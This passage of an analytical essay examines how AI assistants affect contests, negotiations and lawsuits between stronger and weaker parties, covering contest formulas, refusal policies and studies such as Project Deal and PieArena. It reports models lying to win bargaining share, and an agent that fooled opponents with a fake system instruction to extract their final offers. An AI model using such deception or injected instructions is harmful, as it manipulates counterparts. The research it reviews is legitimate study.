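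Roldán-Monés suggests that weaker performers catch up when they can copy the model's answer, and that stronger ones pull ahead when they have to select from it and respond to an opponent. If so, AI would help the tenant more with the letter than at the hearing. The debaters used an early model that fewer than half of them had tried before, so the size of the effect is probably a poor guide to assistants today, though the explanation is more likely to hold. Cruces and colleagues also found that more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, for instance by writing more detailed prompts. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that access did not widen the old gap between academically strong and weak participants, but that skill in using AI became a new source of inequality. Someone who is weak by the usual measures may therefore be skilled at using AI. In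 none of these experiments could one party reuse a good answer in thousands of cases, as the company can.

Even identical multipliers may not preserve the gap, because Tullock's formula may be wrong for a particular contest. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k plays a similar role to r. If k is about 0.23, efforts of 8 and 2 again give the company an 80% chance. But doubling both efforts now widens the difference from 6 to 12 and raises the company's chance to 94%. Adding 4 to each of the original efforts keeps the difference at 6, so the chance stays at 80%.

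| Illustrative effect of the assistant | Efforts | Company's chance, r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | Difference formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 8 and 2 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Doubles both | 16 and 4 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Adds 4 to each | 12 and 6 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Doubles only the company's | 16 and 2 | 74% | 89% | 98% | 96% |
| Doubles only the tenant's | 8 and 4 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 72% |

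Hirshleifer expects the ratio version to fit contests with full information and no refuge for the loser, and the difference version to fit those where information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. In the difference version, someone who makes no effort still has some chance, which seems realistic for deposits, since a busy clerk may refund a tenant who never wrote. But the difference version is a problem for anyone relying on equal access, because under it an assistant that makes everyone twice as effective would favour the company.

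### What a refusal changes

The counterfactual effect of help is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, when the party might have found help elsewhere. Suppose the tenant has no assistant and the company asks for help that would double its effort. With that help, the company's chance is 88.9%. If the assistant refuses and the company has no other source of help, its chance stays at 80%. But the company has a legal department and can subscribe to another assistant. If this substitute multiplies its effort by 1.8 instead of 2, its chance is 14.4/16.4 = 87.8%. The refusal then lowers the company's chance by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 8.9 if it had no substitute.

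The tenant, by contrast, may have no substitute for the assistant. A refusal would then cut the tenant's chance from 33.3% to 20%. Refusals therefore do the most damage to people with few alternatives, and having few alternatives is part of what makes a party weak. Helping the tenant also does far more than refusing the company. The company's chance is 88.9% if it alone doubles its effort but 80% if both sides do, which is an argument for widening access.

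Askell and colleagues include counterfactual impact among the factors that affect how much weight Claude should give a potential harm, with freely available information as their example. But they do not treat it as decisive. When someone asks for detailed steps for making dangerous gases at home, they want Claude to hesitate even if the instructions are available elsewhere, because supplying them readily would be out of character. The same reasoning applies to a lie in a demand letter, which is no more acceptable just because another chatbot would have written it. It applies much less to an honest letter for a rich client. The objection to that letter is its effect on the balance of power, so the objection is weak if refusing would hardly change that balance.

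How easily the company could replace an assistant also depends on the task. Almost any assistant can write a single reply for the company, but a system that reads every inspection file and drafts 2,000 replies overnight may be harder to replace. If the next best system multiplied the company's effort by only 1.2, a refusal would reduce its chance of winning to 82.8%.

### From one answer to a policy

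Suppose a million contests like this one take place each year, and the assistant refuses to help the stronger side in all of them. With the good substitute, the stronger sides win about 878,000 contests instead of 889,000. The policy changes about 11,000 results, but it also denies lawful help to a million users, some of whom are in the right. The benefit and the harm both grow in proportion to the number of refusals, so if one refusal does more harm than good, a million independent refusals do too.

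The calculation changes when conversations affect each other, most directly by changing which substitutes are available. If every leading developer adopted the same refusal, the company's best remaining option might multiply its effort by only 1.1. Together, the refusals would then lower its chance by 7.4 points, to 81.5%. A developer that considers only its own refusal sees an effect of 1.1 points and may reasonably conclude that refusing is pointless, even when a joint refusal would matter. But an agreement among the developers would create something very like the oligarchy that Pepper feared among lawyers.

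Effects can also build up over time. Suppose the company spends part of its winnings on better methods and improves its effort by 5% a year relative to its tenants'. After ten years, the ratio has risen from 4 to about 6.5, and the company's chance of winning has risen from 80% to 87%. An assistant that assessed each dispute separately would find almost nothing to object to in any one year.

Users also adapt to a policy, by posing as small landlords or splitting up large requests. Askell and colleagues suggest that thinking in terms of policies can help Claude with users who split up a harmful task. This works best when the parts appear in the same conversation. If they are spread across 2,000 separate conversations, the developer is more likely than the assistant to notice the pattern.

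### Unknown r, wasted effort and created value

A rule-writer would need a value for r to use the formula. Doubling the company's effort adds about 9 percentage points to its chance of winning when r = 1 but only about 4 when r = 2, because at r = 2 the company was already winning nearly every time. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, found a large theoretical literature on such formulas but few attempts to estimate them. Researchers can't usually observe effort, so they use substitutes such as casualties in civil wars. Professional basketball has excellent records, but Jia still had to discard games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players once the result is settled. Deposit disputes are much less well documented, and many end without any record.

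The calculations so far also treat each side's effort as fixed, but people decide how hard to fight. Suppose r = 1, each unit of effort has a constant cost, and each side maximises its expected winnings minus what it spends. Each side then spends p(1 − p) times the prize, where p is its chance of winning, so two equally strong sides fighting over $2,400 spend $600 each. If an assistant halves the cost of writing a page for both, they still spend $600 each and have even chances, but they write twice as many pages, which someone has to read. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) has a similar result for any number of equal players: effort rises as its cost falls, while everyone's chances stay the same. Something like this may be happening in research funding. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in proposals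 that people have linked to AI.

Helping the weaker side can increase this waste. When the company has an 80% chance of winning, each side spends $384. If an assistant helps the tenant and lowers that chance to 67%, each side spends $533, because a closer contest is more worth fighting. A fairer result may justify the extra $298 in total spending, but the calculation should include it.

Some contests create value, so the extra effort in them is not wasted. Jia and colleagues describe a model of innovation by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms test designs and the firm with the best one wins the patent. If one firm tests eight designs and another tests two, the best of the ten comes from the first firm 80% of the time, as in the raffle. Doubling both numbers doesn't change the odds, but the public gets the best of 20 designs instead of ten. If each design's value is a random number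 between 0 and 1, the expected value of the winner rises from 0.91 to 0.95. An assistant that refused to help the larger firm in order to protect its rival would make the product slightly worse for every buyer.

### Hearing from one side

The formula also leaves out who is in the right. Jia and colleagues discuss a version for lawsuits that multiplies each side's effort by a weight, so that the side in the right gets more from the same amount of work. Suppose the weight is 4 for that side and 1 for the other. If the tenant is right, the company's effort of 8 and the tenant's effort of 2 both count as 8, and the company's chance of winning is 50%. If the company is right, its effort counts as 32 against the tenant's 2, and its chance is 94%. Extra help for the tenant makes a just result more likely in the first case and an unjust one more likely in the second. An assistant that has heard only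 the tenant's account usually can't tell which case it is in.

A policy of refusing stronger parties can hurt weaker ones if the assistant misjudges who is weaker. Suppose it receives a million requests from stronger parties and, in other contests, a million from weaker ones, and none of their opponents has an assistant. It tries to refuse only the stronger parties but misjudges 10% of each group. The 900,000 stronger parties it refuses turn to the good substitute and lose about 9,800 contests they would otherwise have won. The 100,000 weaker parties it refuses by mistake lose about 13,300 such contests if they have no substitute, so the policy leaves weaker parties worse off overall. It would help them only if the error rate were below about 7.5%. But if the weaker parties can use the same substitute as the stronger, they lose only about 2,300 contests, and the policy helps weaker parties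 overall.

Askell and colleagues argue that the reason a person gives for a request can make an innocent explanation more or less likely even when Claude can't verify it, and that someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the tenant whose landlord lied.

The developer can estimate these effects better than the assistant can, because it can study many conversations and test how much different users gain. It could then write the result into a general rule, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess about a particular tenant. But the developer's records cover only its own users, so a tenant who has never used the assistant, and who may be the weakest party, appears in them only through the landlord's description.

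## Negotiation between people with unequal assistants

Researchers can measure the effect of unequal assistants more directly in negotiation than in most contests, because they can give the two parties different models and compare the prices they agree on. Negotiators divide something between them, and both can lose it by failing to agree, whereas one side takes the prize in the contests Tullock's formula describes.

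### What gives a negotiator power

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests models on business-school exercises and defines the usual terms. A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement is what it gets if the talks fail. Its gain from a deal is the deal's value minus the value of that alternative. The two parties' gains add up to the total pie, and each party's fraction of the pie is its pie share. In the deposit dispute with even odds in court, going to court was worth $900 to the tenant, and the company would pay up to $2,100 to avoid it. The pie is therefore $1,200, and an even split means a refund of $1,500.

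A person with a better alternative to a deal can negotiate a better deal, even if they never use the alternative. Suppose an assistant shows the tenant how to attend the hearing by video, which cuts the cost of going to court from $300 to $100. Going to court is now worth $1,100 to the tenant, and an even split means a refund of $1,600. An assistant can also find another buyer, another employer or a free legal clinic, if one exists.

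Time gives power to whoever can afford to wait. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the parties take turns making offers, and a party values a dollar agreed one round later at only δ dollars now. The party that makes the first offer gets this share:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Here δ₁ is the first party's patience and δ₂ is the other side's. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.4, the first party gets 94%. If the values are swapped, it gets 16%. A tenant who needs the money for the next deposit has a low δ.

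Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, examined patience in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Buyers took 71% of the gains when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40% when the seller was much more patient. The experiment could explain only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that. Liang and Xu point out that an agent's patience is a setting, so an assistant can bargain patiently for someone who is in a hurry. But the delay still hurts that person, and a landlord may well guess that a former tenant needs the money.

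Information is probably the easiest kind of power for an assistant to supply, since a tenant can learn the 14-day rule by asking one question. Knowing what the other side wants is less useful if the agent bargains badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) simulated car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty, and gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The agents understood the list, but when only the seller had one, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one, because sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return.

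Revealing one's own limit is a more obvious mistake. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyer agents not to disclose their budgets unless necessary. Many disclosed them anyway when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price because the seller had raised its price to match the budget.

Skill, the ability to get better terms from the same alternatives, deadlines and facts, is what an assistant changes most directly. Much of it seems to lie in the opening offer. Cosentino and colleagues found that final prices followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed the parties' valuations. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) identifies aggressive opening offers as the most distinctive difference between models.

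### Project Deal

The best evidence involving real people's goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company set up a week-long marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, where Claude models did all the buying and selling. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each person's answers became the instructions for their own agent, which posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them.

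Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned only after a survey how the versions differed and which one was real. The real version was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

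In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same items across all four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was $20.05 and the median was $12.00, so each advantage was about an eighth of the mean. The difference was much larger for some items. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. The same buyer bought a broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

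The participants' ratings barely reflected any of this. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side and either end meant that it badly favoured one. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, by about 0.2 points out of 7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

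That last comparison is weak evidence of indifference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to choose the same model for the preference to be significant at the 5% level, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence because they cover many more deals.

Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, perhaps because they had better things to sell. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not significant.

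The participants were volunteers selling unwanted possessions to colleagues and had little reason to haggle over a few dollars. Anthropic also notes that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. But participants in the mixed markets were assigned models at random, so the gap there can't be the result of better negotiators choosing the better assistant.

### Do stronger agents enlarge the total or take more of it?

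The price differences in Project Deal reflect how buyers and sellers split the value of a deal, since a dollar more for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The extra deals Opus agents made may have created value that would otherwise have gone unrealised, or Opus agents may have taken them from Haiku agents in the same market. There is no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, and two of those included Haiku.

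*The Automated but Risky Game* can show only how buyers and sellers divide the gains from a sale, because its agents bargained only over price. Its nine models bought and sold 50 products, including cars, electronics and property. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargaining with a copy of itself. Weaker models that bought from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and weaker models that sold to it accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. The 7% to 14% is a fall in the sale price, although the paper calls it a loss of profit. The seller's costs stay the same, so profit must have fallen by a greater percentage.

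The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If real markets work like this, a shop that upgrades its assistant will gain more than a customer who does the same.

*PieArena* can measure the total value of a deal separately from how it is divided, because some of its exercises involve several terms that the parties value differently. In one such job negotiation, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0% of the largest possible total, while pairs of trained business students achieved 87.4%. Other capable models did worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%. When GPT-5 bargained with students over a property, where price was the only issue, it took 60.3% of the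 total. In a hiring negotiation with several terms, against students who had just been coached for it, GPT-5 took 46.2%, and the difference from an even split could easily be chance.

Some of that larger share may come from lying. Models in *PieArena* that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, and many lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in negotiations over several terms and 50.4% in those over price alone. Other models judged what counted as a lie, so the exact rates are uncertain. Gaining an advantage by lying is objectionable however equal the parties are, and all three candidate answers share a minimum standard that rules it out.

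In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which public projects to fund. More capable agents raised the joint result but also extracted more from weaker opponents. Giving a model more computing time to think did not reliably help it bargain.

A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), distinguishes a large share from an exploitative one in the item and treaty games by comparing the result with the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The thesis reports strong signs of exploitation in both games. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe treaty bargaining as the game least affected by differences in capability, so it remains unclear which kinds of negotiation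 protect a weaker agent.

A larger total may not make up for the weaker side's smaller share. Suppose two weak agents achieve 80 points out of a possible 100 and split them evenly, so each side gets 40. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and raises the total to 96. If it takes 55%, the weaker side gets 43.2 and is better off. If it takes 60%, the weaker side gets 38.4 and is worse off. The weaker side breaks even when the stronger agent takes about 58%.

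It is also hard to predict which agent will negotiate better. Liang and Xu found that capability predicted shares among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 took 52% of the gains when buying from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini took only 35% when buying from GPT-5.2. The pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to OpenAI's and Google's flagships. A user who picked an assistant from a general ranking could therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

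### Warm agents and unused leverage

The results of a large competition at MIT seem more hopeful. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents did better on every main measure, though dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim much value.

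A warm agent can still bargain hard. Another successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It claimed value for itself while leaving its counterparts with a good impression. A warm agent like this may be harder for the other person to guard against than a ruthless one.

The competition also included an agent that was effective at deceiving its opponents into revealing their best and final offers. It sent them what looked like a system instruction and promised that it would not see their answers.

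Some models have made little use of a strong bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with copies of themselves. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Across six scenarios, the researchers varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. When the models had full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in every scenario, and GPT-4.1-nano's was always close to $235,000. People who had done the original exercise, which had no such differences in power, typically settled at $230,000.

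Small models from 2025 are a poor guide to current assistants, but Liang and Xu found a milder version of the same pattern in larger ones. Under their theoretical benchmark, the buyer would get about 91% of the gains when the buyer was much more patient and 13% when the seller was. The buyer actually got 71% and 40%, which is closer to an even split. When agents underuse their leverage, the weaker party gets more than its position would normally command. Rule-writers shouldn't rely on this, because a company that negotiates thousands of times a year has a strong reason to find or train an agent that uses its leverage fully.

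### Losing without noticing

The person whose Haiku agent sold the bike for $38 could not have known at the time that the same buyer would pay $65. The difference became visible only because Anthropic ran the market more than once. Participants in Project Deal could compare four sets of results, where an ordinary market would have shown them one, and even then those with the weaker model did not rate their deals as less fair.

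This undermines consent and complaints, which people usually rely on to keep bargaining fair. The bike's owner had agreed to let an agent bargain and would presumably have approved a sale at $38, but nobody had told the owner that the agent was weak. People complain about losses they can point to, and a price that is 12% too low looks much like any other price. Customers also won't abandon a bad negotiator if they believe it is good. A developer therefore can't infer from a lack of complaints that its cheaper model serves people well in negotiations.

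Small losses to individuals can add up to a large gain for a party that negotiates with many of them. Suppose the property company settles 2,000 deposit disputes a year, and a better agent lowers the average refund from $1,500 to $1,350. Few tenants would notice the missing $150, but the company would save $300,000 a year.

Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote *The Automated but Risky Game*, thinks it would help if firms were more open about their use of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). With disclosure, the tenant would at least know to be careful, but not how much worse their own assistant is. Finding that out requires running the same negotiation with different models, which developers are well placed to do, as Anthropic has shown.

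AI developers are partly responsible for the gap, since they generally charge more for their stronger models, so a richer party can buy a more skilled negotiator. An assistant can do little about this within a conversation. An Opus agent haggling over a bike usually doesn't know whether it faces the weaker Haiku, another Opus or a human, so it has no good basis for adjusting its offers. The developer, or whoever runs the marketplace, could do more, for example by giving both parties the same model or offering a model as a confidential mediator.

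### Does the freedom to walk away make hard bargaining fair?

A defender of hard bargaining can reply that all these losses are only smaller gains. Either side may refuse any offer, so each accepts only a deal it prefers to its alternative. Bargaining then determines how the two sides divide a benefit, and leaves neither worse off than without a deal. The freedom to leave also restrains greed, as "The Art of the Deal" found.

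This reply holds only if the agents refuse bad deals. Liang and Xu instructed theirs to reject contracts that would lose money, but in negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract 19.2% of the time. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering accounted for almost all the failures, so the problem should fade as cheap assistants improve. Until then, people with the cheapest assistants benefit least from being free to walk away.

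Even a competent agent needs to know when it is worth walking away. The bike's seller could refuse $38, but being able to refuse was little help without some reason to think the buyer would pay more. An assistant can provide part of that reason by checking what similar items have sold for.

The parties can also affect each other's alternatives to a deal. Suppose the company offers the tenant $950. Court is worth $900 to the tenant, so the tenant gains $50 by accepting, while the company gains $1,150. Both were free to refuse, but the tenant's alternative is poor partly because the company is holding the money and the tenant must pay to get it back. If the company also missed the 14-day deadline, the tenant is giving up most of a sum that the law already awards them. The deal then looks like a benefit to the tenant only because the no-deal outcome used for comparison already includes the company's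 wrongdoing.

The reply works well for two colleagues haggling over a snowboard. Neither needs the deal, each could find another buyer or seller, and an honest assistant can bargain as hard as its principal likes. The reply is much weaker when the principal controls the other side's alternatives, or makes the same deal with thousands of people who each have poor alternatives. An assistant can sometimes recognise these situations from the request itself, as when a company asks for a settlement strategy for 2,000 former tenants.

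An assistant can do much for the weaker side without bargaining less hard for its principal. It can look for terms that one party can easily grant and that matter a great deal to the other. If the tenant would value a truthful reference at $200 and writing one costs the company almost nothing, a $1,400 refund with the reference is better for both than $1,500 without it.

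## Litigation between rich and poor parties

A tenant who cannot agree with a landlord about a deposit can sue, and a judge with no stake in the money decides who gets it. If the landlord is a company, its size should matter less than the facts, but *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) explains why size often matters anyway.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter, an American law professor, divides litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who take part in many similar cases. Repeat players risk little in each case and have the resources to pursue their long-run interests. Most are richer than their opponents, but not all, and a wealthy person on trial for a crime is a one-shotter.

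Some of the repeat player's advantages come from experience. Galanter notes that a repeat player shapes the transaction before any dispute begins, for example by writing the standard contract and requiring the security deposit. It has specialists, so each new case costs little to start, and it gets to know court staff. Galanter quotes a study of a court where the clerk scheduled cases to suit the heaviest users and tended to be more receptive to a creditor's story than to a debtor's, because the clerk knew the creditor.

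A repeat player can also risk losing individual cases because its results average out over many. In the earlier example, going to court was worth an average of $900 to the tenant, but a tenant who can't risk getting nothing might accept $700. If all 2,000 tenants who leave each year did so, the company would save $400,000.

Influence over the rules is the most important advantage for lasting shifts in power. Suppose the company's lease charges every departing tenant $150 for repainting, and a tenant with a good argument that the charge is unlawful reaches a court whose rulings set precedents. Losing would cost the company $300,000 a year. It can offer that tenant the full $2,400 to settle, and the charge survives. When a tenant has a weak argument, the company fights to a judgment. Galanter expects precedents to lean towards repeat players over time, because they choose which cases go to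 judgment. He cites car manufacturers that could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer's claim they could have settled for $10,000, to get a favourable reading of the law.

Giving both sides good assistants would not prevent this. The tenant gains nothing from a precedent, so an honest assistant should recommend taking the $2,400, and the next tenant would still have to pay for the repainting.

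### How often do the "haves" win?

Galanter called his article speculative. It drew on figures such as Craig Wanner's sample of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities, in which businesses and governments brought almost six in ten cases, and won more and lost less than individual plaintiffs. These results fit the theory but do not establish it, since a lender with a signed contract may have a better case than the average individual.

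Later tests gave mixed results. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined nearly 6,000 decisions by 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970 and found that stronger parties had an average advantage of only about five percentage points. Stacia Haynie (1994) found that weaker parties did better in the Philippine Supreme Court. Studies of the US federal appeals courts have found larger gaps, but the federal government accounts for much of the difference, and it chooses its appeals carefully. Galanter reports that the government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the US Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs.

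*A Classic at 25* (1999), a sceptical comment on the article's anniversary, concluded that it was still unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead in litigation, and that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters there. It also argued that success in court has relatively little to do with why powerful people do well in life. This is a fair criticism of a theory about courts, but it strengthens the concern about assistants. If the company's main advantage is the lease, an assistant may help it more by drafting the lease than by drafting its court papers.

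Win rates are also a poor test of the theory. A company that settles every case it expects to lose will win most of the rest, whatever the quality of its lawyers. Experiments that assign help at random avoid the problem. In a trial in Manhattan's housing court, Carroll Seron and colleagues (2001) found that judges ruled against about half of the tenants in the control group but fewer than a third of those offered a lawyer. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak (2012) ran a similar trial with people appealing over unemployment benefits. An offer of help from law students delayed the decision by about two weeks and made no significant difference to who won: 76% of those offered help did, compared with 72% of the control group. One possible reason is that the judges in benefit appeals question the parties directly, so help may matter most where the court leaves people to manage the procedure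 alone.

### Equality of arms

Equality of arms is the principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage. The best-known case about it began when McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel over a six-page leaflet, "What's Wrong with McDonald's?". English legal aid, which pays for lawyers from public funds, did not cover libel, so the two campaigners defended themselves with occasional help from volunteer lawyers. The trial lasted 313 days, the longest in English history according to 5RB's *Steel & Morris v United Kingdom*. They lost, and the judge awarded McDonald's £60,000, which an appeal reduced to £40,000. A minister told Parliament that the company had spent an estimated £10 million on the case (Hansard, 2005).

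In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that the UK had breached Steel and Morris's rights to a fair hearing and to free expression. The court said that whether a fair hearing requires legal aid depends on what is at stake, how complicated the law and procedure are, and how well the person can represent themselves. Steel and Morris were articulate and resourceful, but the case involved about 40,000 pages of documents and 130 witnesses. Neither sporadic help from volunteers nor a patient judge could replace sustained work by an experienced libel lawyer who knew the case.

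The court allowed states to refuse legal aid to people who can pay or whose case is weak, and did not require them to bring the poorer side up to the level of the richer one. Large companies could still sue for libel, and the judgment did not require McDonald's to fight less hard. In 2002 the same court had found no breach when a journalist, John McVicar, defended a simpler libel claim without legal aid.

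Equality of arms therefore guarantees the weaker side a minimum without limiting the stronger side. Someone writing rules on this principle would try to give the tenant competent help and would have no reason to weaken the company's. A government might argue that every litigant now has the help that Steel and Morris lacked, since an assistant can read 40,000 pages and doesn't tire over 313 days in court. Evidence from American courts gives that argument limited support so far.

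### AI and people without lawyers

People without lawyers are using AI to sue. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of their complaints with signs of AI use rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026). These figures are uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, an account of the same research, reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimates against filings that almost certainly came from AI because they contained invented cases.

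The number of cases involving someone without a lawyer has grown too. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with an unrepresented party was about 11% for nearly two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases reached 41,490 that year, up from an earlier average of 23,210. The growth came mainly in types of case where much of the work is writing an account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patents or securities fraud.

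Results have changed much less. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before the change and 63% after it. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. But because there were more cases, settlements rose from about 390 per quarter to more than 900. If AI caused that increase, it helped several hundred more people each quarter get something from the other side, even though it did little for the average case.

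*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared individual complaints filed pro se (without a lawyer). Those whose style suggested AI drafting had 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the others. The win rates were 6.4% for the AI-style complaints and 8.4% for the rest, but only 47 of the AI-style cases had reached a clear judgment, so that difference means little.

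The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made complaints worse, because many of these plaintiffs might not have sued without it, and their cases may have been weaker from the start. The method also misses anyone who used AI well enough to leave no trace, and the complaints date from 2025 or earlier, when models were much less capable. Procedure may be a more lasting problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers lack procedural knowledge, which is a separate obstacle from legal reasoning. For example, someone could file a claim in the wrong court even if a model had analysed it correctly.

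Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI explains the rise. It points to growing household debt and to federal agencies that stopped bringing cases on people's behalf. It also objects to treating people without lawyers as a burden when their results seem to have improved slightly. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they have not proved that AI caused the rise. AI probably played some role, given the timing, the types of case and the spread across nearly every state, but its share of the increase is unknown.

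Invented citations are the best-documented harm. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin's database held 1,058 American cases of improper AI use by early June 2026, about 60% involving people without lawyers and 40% involving lawyers. By 10 October the American total was 1,492, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor. These totals include only cases that a court noticed and wrote about. Riana Pfefferkorn reviewed 114 cases for Stanford CIS (2025) and found that most of the lawyers involved worked alone or in small firms. A large firm can assign somebody to check every citation, so the same flaw in a model does more damage to the side with fewer people.

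### Which side gains more?

Large law firms also use AI. Harvey, which sells legal AI tools, counted about half of the 100 highest-grossing American firms among its customers by late 2025. Their use is harder to measure because good lawyers edit what they file. Shah and Levy found indirect evidence of it by counting docket entries, which are the filings, orders and other events that a court records. The number of entries in the first 180 days of a case rose by 38% in cases where one side had no lawyer and by 23% in cases where both sides had one. Results barely changed in either kind of case despite the extra entries, much as the contest formula predicts when drafting becomes easier for everyone.

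The one-shotter gains more at the filing stage, because a person who previously could not write a complaint now can. But this mostly helps people who sue. The number of federal plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167 a year, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The new plaintiffs also do not seem to be mainly the poorest people. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

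Debt collection could look very different, because the repeat player usually sues, and many defendants never respond, so the collector wins by default. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that the Stanford estimates leave these cases out. Contract cases are rising in state courts, but a court researcher quoted in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* could not tell whether collectors or people without lawyers were behind the increase. If collectors can now prepare claims in bulk for almost nothing, they may gain more than all the new federal plaintiffs together.

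Once a case is under way, an assistant can give the tenant some of the kind of expertise the company has, but not 2,000 other cases over which to spread the risk, or a reason to care about precedent. A tenants' union could provide both, and Galanter thought organising one-shotters into repeat players was among the more promising remedies.

### Strong argument and attrition

A party can win a lawsuit by persuading the judge with a strong argument, or by attrition, which means exhausting the other side's money through motions, delays and demands for documents that matter mainly because they are expensive to answer. The same filing can serve either purpose, so the distinction depends on why it is worth filing. A useful test is whether the party would still file it against an opponent who could afford to answer everything.

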